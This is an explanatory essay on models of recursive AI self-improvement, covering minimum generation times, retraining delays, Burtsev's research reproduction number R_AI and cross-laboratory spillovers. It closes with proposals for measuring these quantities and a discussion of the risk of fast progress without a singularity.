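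But faster researchers might do more in each round. If a doubling always takes 24 months of work at human speed, a month of work at 32 times human speed yields 1.3 doublings and raises the speed to 81 times human speed. The next three months raise it to about 830 times, then to 20 trillion times, then to a multiple with about 250 billion digits. These speeds are all finite, so the theorem holds, but a minimum generation time doesn't keep growth manageable by itself. Some other limit would have to do that, such as the number of experiments that fit into a month.

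The example also shows why generation time differs from doubling time, the figure that researchers usually report. In the third month, speed doubles more than once a day on average, although each round still takes a month. Doubling time can therefore fall towards zero without growth reaching a singularity.

### Is there a shortest possible round?

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. The feedback loops in AI have very different lengths. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, improving pretraining takes months, and an AI can rewrite the software tools around a finished model in seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly unless the slower loops advance too. Another reason to expect a minimum generation time is that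 some computations have to wait for earlier ones, as Trammell observes, and buying more chips doesn't shorten that sequence.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a more optimistic case for shortening the rounds. Training a leading model took about three months at the time. A developer can use a doubling of software efficiency to halve that time instead of training a better model. On Forethought's median assumptions, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. Halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling, so the acceleration takes roughly 20% longer but still happens.

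Retraining causes a longer delay if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In a simple simulation, AI capability becomes infinite after 16 months if the first training run takes 100 days, after ten months if it takes 30 days, and after five months if no retraining is needed. Some improvements avoid the delay because they make a finished model cheaper to run or give it better tools.

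These simulations can reach infinity only because they set no minimum on training time. Cutting a run from 100 days to one day would use up almost seven doublings of efficiency, which is plausible if software can improve by many factors of ten. Cutting it to one second would use up about 16 more. Testing the new model would probably then take far longer than training it. Retraining time is therefore a strong objection to a singularity, but only a weak one to a period of acceleration.

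### From human speed to machine speed

If each round takes at least some minimum time and improves AI by a constant percentage, an intelligence explosion passes through four phases. Ord finds this path quite plausible.

| Phase | Generation time | Growth of A | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the research | Long and steady | Exponential | 1 |
| AI takes over more of the work | Falling | Faster than exponential | Above 1 |
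| AI does all the research | At its minimum | Exponential, but much faster | 1 |
| AI nears a ceiling | At its minimum | Slowing down | Below 1 |

A power law fitted to the second phase would predict a singularity that never comes. Suppose each round doubles A, the first takes a year, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before until the rounds reach a minimum of one month. Extrapolating from the early rounds gives a singularity after ten years. The extrapolation is correct for the first 9.2 years, while A doubles 24 times, but then the rounds stop getting shorter. At ten years A has grown about 8.6 billion-fold, and it continues to double every month.

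The phases describe what an explosion might look like if one happened. In an interview Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours in July 2026, Ord said self-improvement probably wouldn't cause one.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Ord's theorem concerns what happens after infinitely many rounds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, asks whether a small improvement grows or fades from one round to the next. Epidemiologists ask a similar question when they estimate how many people each infected person infects. Burtsev's reproduction number is

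R_AI = χa/σ

- a is how strongly a gain in capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way;
- χ is the share of that effect that survives testing and training and reaches the next system;
- σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises.

Improvements in capability grow from round to round if R_AI is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Capability here is the logarithm of how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks. If χa and σ are constant and there is no delay, the model becomes the power law, with χa in place of λ and σ in place of β. R_AI then equals r, the returns to research.

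What Burtsev adds is a delay, τ, between a gain in capability and the faster research that results. Imagine that a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Rising difficulty wears this lead away, while the better AI that it produced one delay earlier builds it up again. When research is very fast, the two effects balance almost at once, and the lead equals R_AI times what it was one delay earlier. It therefore grows by a factor of R_AI in each period τ, which is a growth rate of

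ln(R_AI)/τ

The laboratory cannot exceed this maximum by adding researchers or chips. The next table uses an R_AI of 1.5 and a τ of half a year. At the slowest speed, rising difficulty alone would reduce a lead by about 10% each year.

| Speed of research | Yearly growth of the lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 121% |
| Unlimited | 125% |

The last tenfold increase in research speed hardly matters. Either halving the delay or increasing R_AI from 1.5 to 2.25 would raise the maximum from 2.25-fold to about fivefold a year.

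### Why fast progress is weak evidence

In the basic model, more staff or chips speed up the feedback and the rise in difficulty equally, so R_AI doesn't change. A rich laboratory could progress quickly with an R_AI of 0.5. Another might have an R_AI of 1.1 and nothing visible to show for it, because at the slowest speed in the table its lead would grow by only about 1% a year. A steep benchmark curve therefore can't show which side of the threshold a laboratory is on. (Extra chips could still change R_AI indirectly, for example by letting more of the AI's ideas through testing.)

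Burtsev also assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit, which he calls the frontier. Research becomes infinitely hard as it approaches the frontier, so R_AI eventually drops below 1 and the amplification ends. A scientific breakthrough could move the frontier and start another episode of amplification.

In Burtsev's simulations, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the frontier. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence, as a capability of 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure loosely based on expert surveys.

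| Strength of feedback, a | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev picked the values of a to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so the dates aren't forecasts. In the third row, R_AI is above 1 only while capability is between about 0.1 and 0.3, so amplification ends before the interval from AGI to ASI begins. Feedback still shortens that interval from 72 years to 12, so in this model R_AI doesn't have to be above 1 for feedback to save decades.

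### Several laboratories together

A discovery at one laboratory can help others through papers, shared software or people who change jobs. Suppose three laboratories each have an R_AI of 0.6 on their own, and each unit of improvement at one also leads to 0.25 units at each of the other two. One unit then produces 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 units across the three after one round, and 1.21 after two. Improvements grow across the group even though they would fade in any of the laboratories alone. If secrecy cut each transfer to 0.15, the total after one round would be 0.9, and improvements would fade in the group too. When the laboratories are unequal, the test uses the largest eigenvalue, as it did for software and chips.

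Burtsev simulates both arrangements with invented transfer rates. Three laboratories that share a great deal get from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, while three secretive ones take 6.1 years, even though they put in 25% more effort and have shorter delays. A regulator who examined each company separately could find them all below the threshold and miss that the industry was above it.

### What would have to be measured?

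Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Release dates are a poor substitute because a company can use a new model in its own research before releasing it, and because the gap between models can be much longer than the training time. Forethought estimated a gap of one to two years between leading models when training took about three months.

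We can't infer the minimum generation time from past generation times. Rounds of 12, 6 and 3 months are consistent with a series that keeps halving and with one that is about to stop halving. But engineers could estimate how quickly they could train and test a model under the best conditions, which may be easier than estimating an exponent to within a tenth.

Estimating R_AI requires more data on how much improvements in AI raise research output, how much of that gain reaches the next system, how quickly research gets harder, and how much companies learn from each other. Burtsev notes that existing evidence doesn't separate the first three. A randomised trial comparing old and new models inside a company would help measure the gain in research output, but it would have to follow the results into the next model to measure how much of that gain carries over.

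### Danger without a singularity

Progress could still be dangerously fast even if a minimum generation time rules out a singularity. Ord considers what would happen if AI made research ten times as fast, so that A(t) becomes A(10t). Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old pace. A three-month lead over a rival would be equal to a lead of two and a half years at the old pace, which could make it much harder for the rival to catch up. Larger jumps between models would also give society less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems before stronger ones arrived.

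Solomonoff had a similar worry in 1985 about a scientific community a hundred times as large. The previous century had produced relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and he asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year.

A constant speed-up leaves the growth exponent p unchanged, so someone who tracked only the exponent would not notice it.
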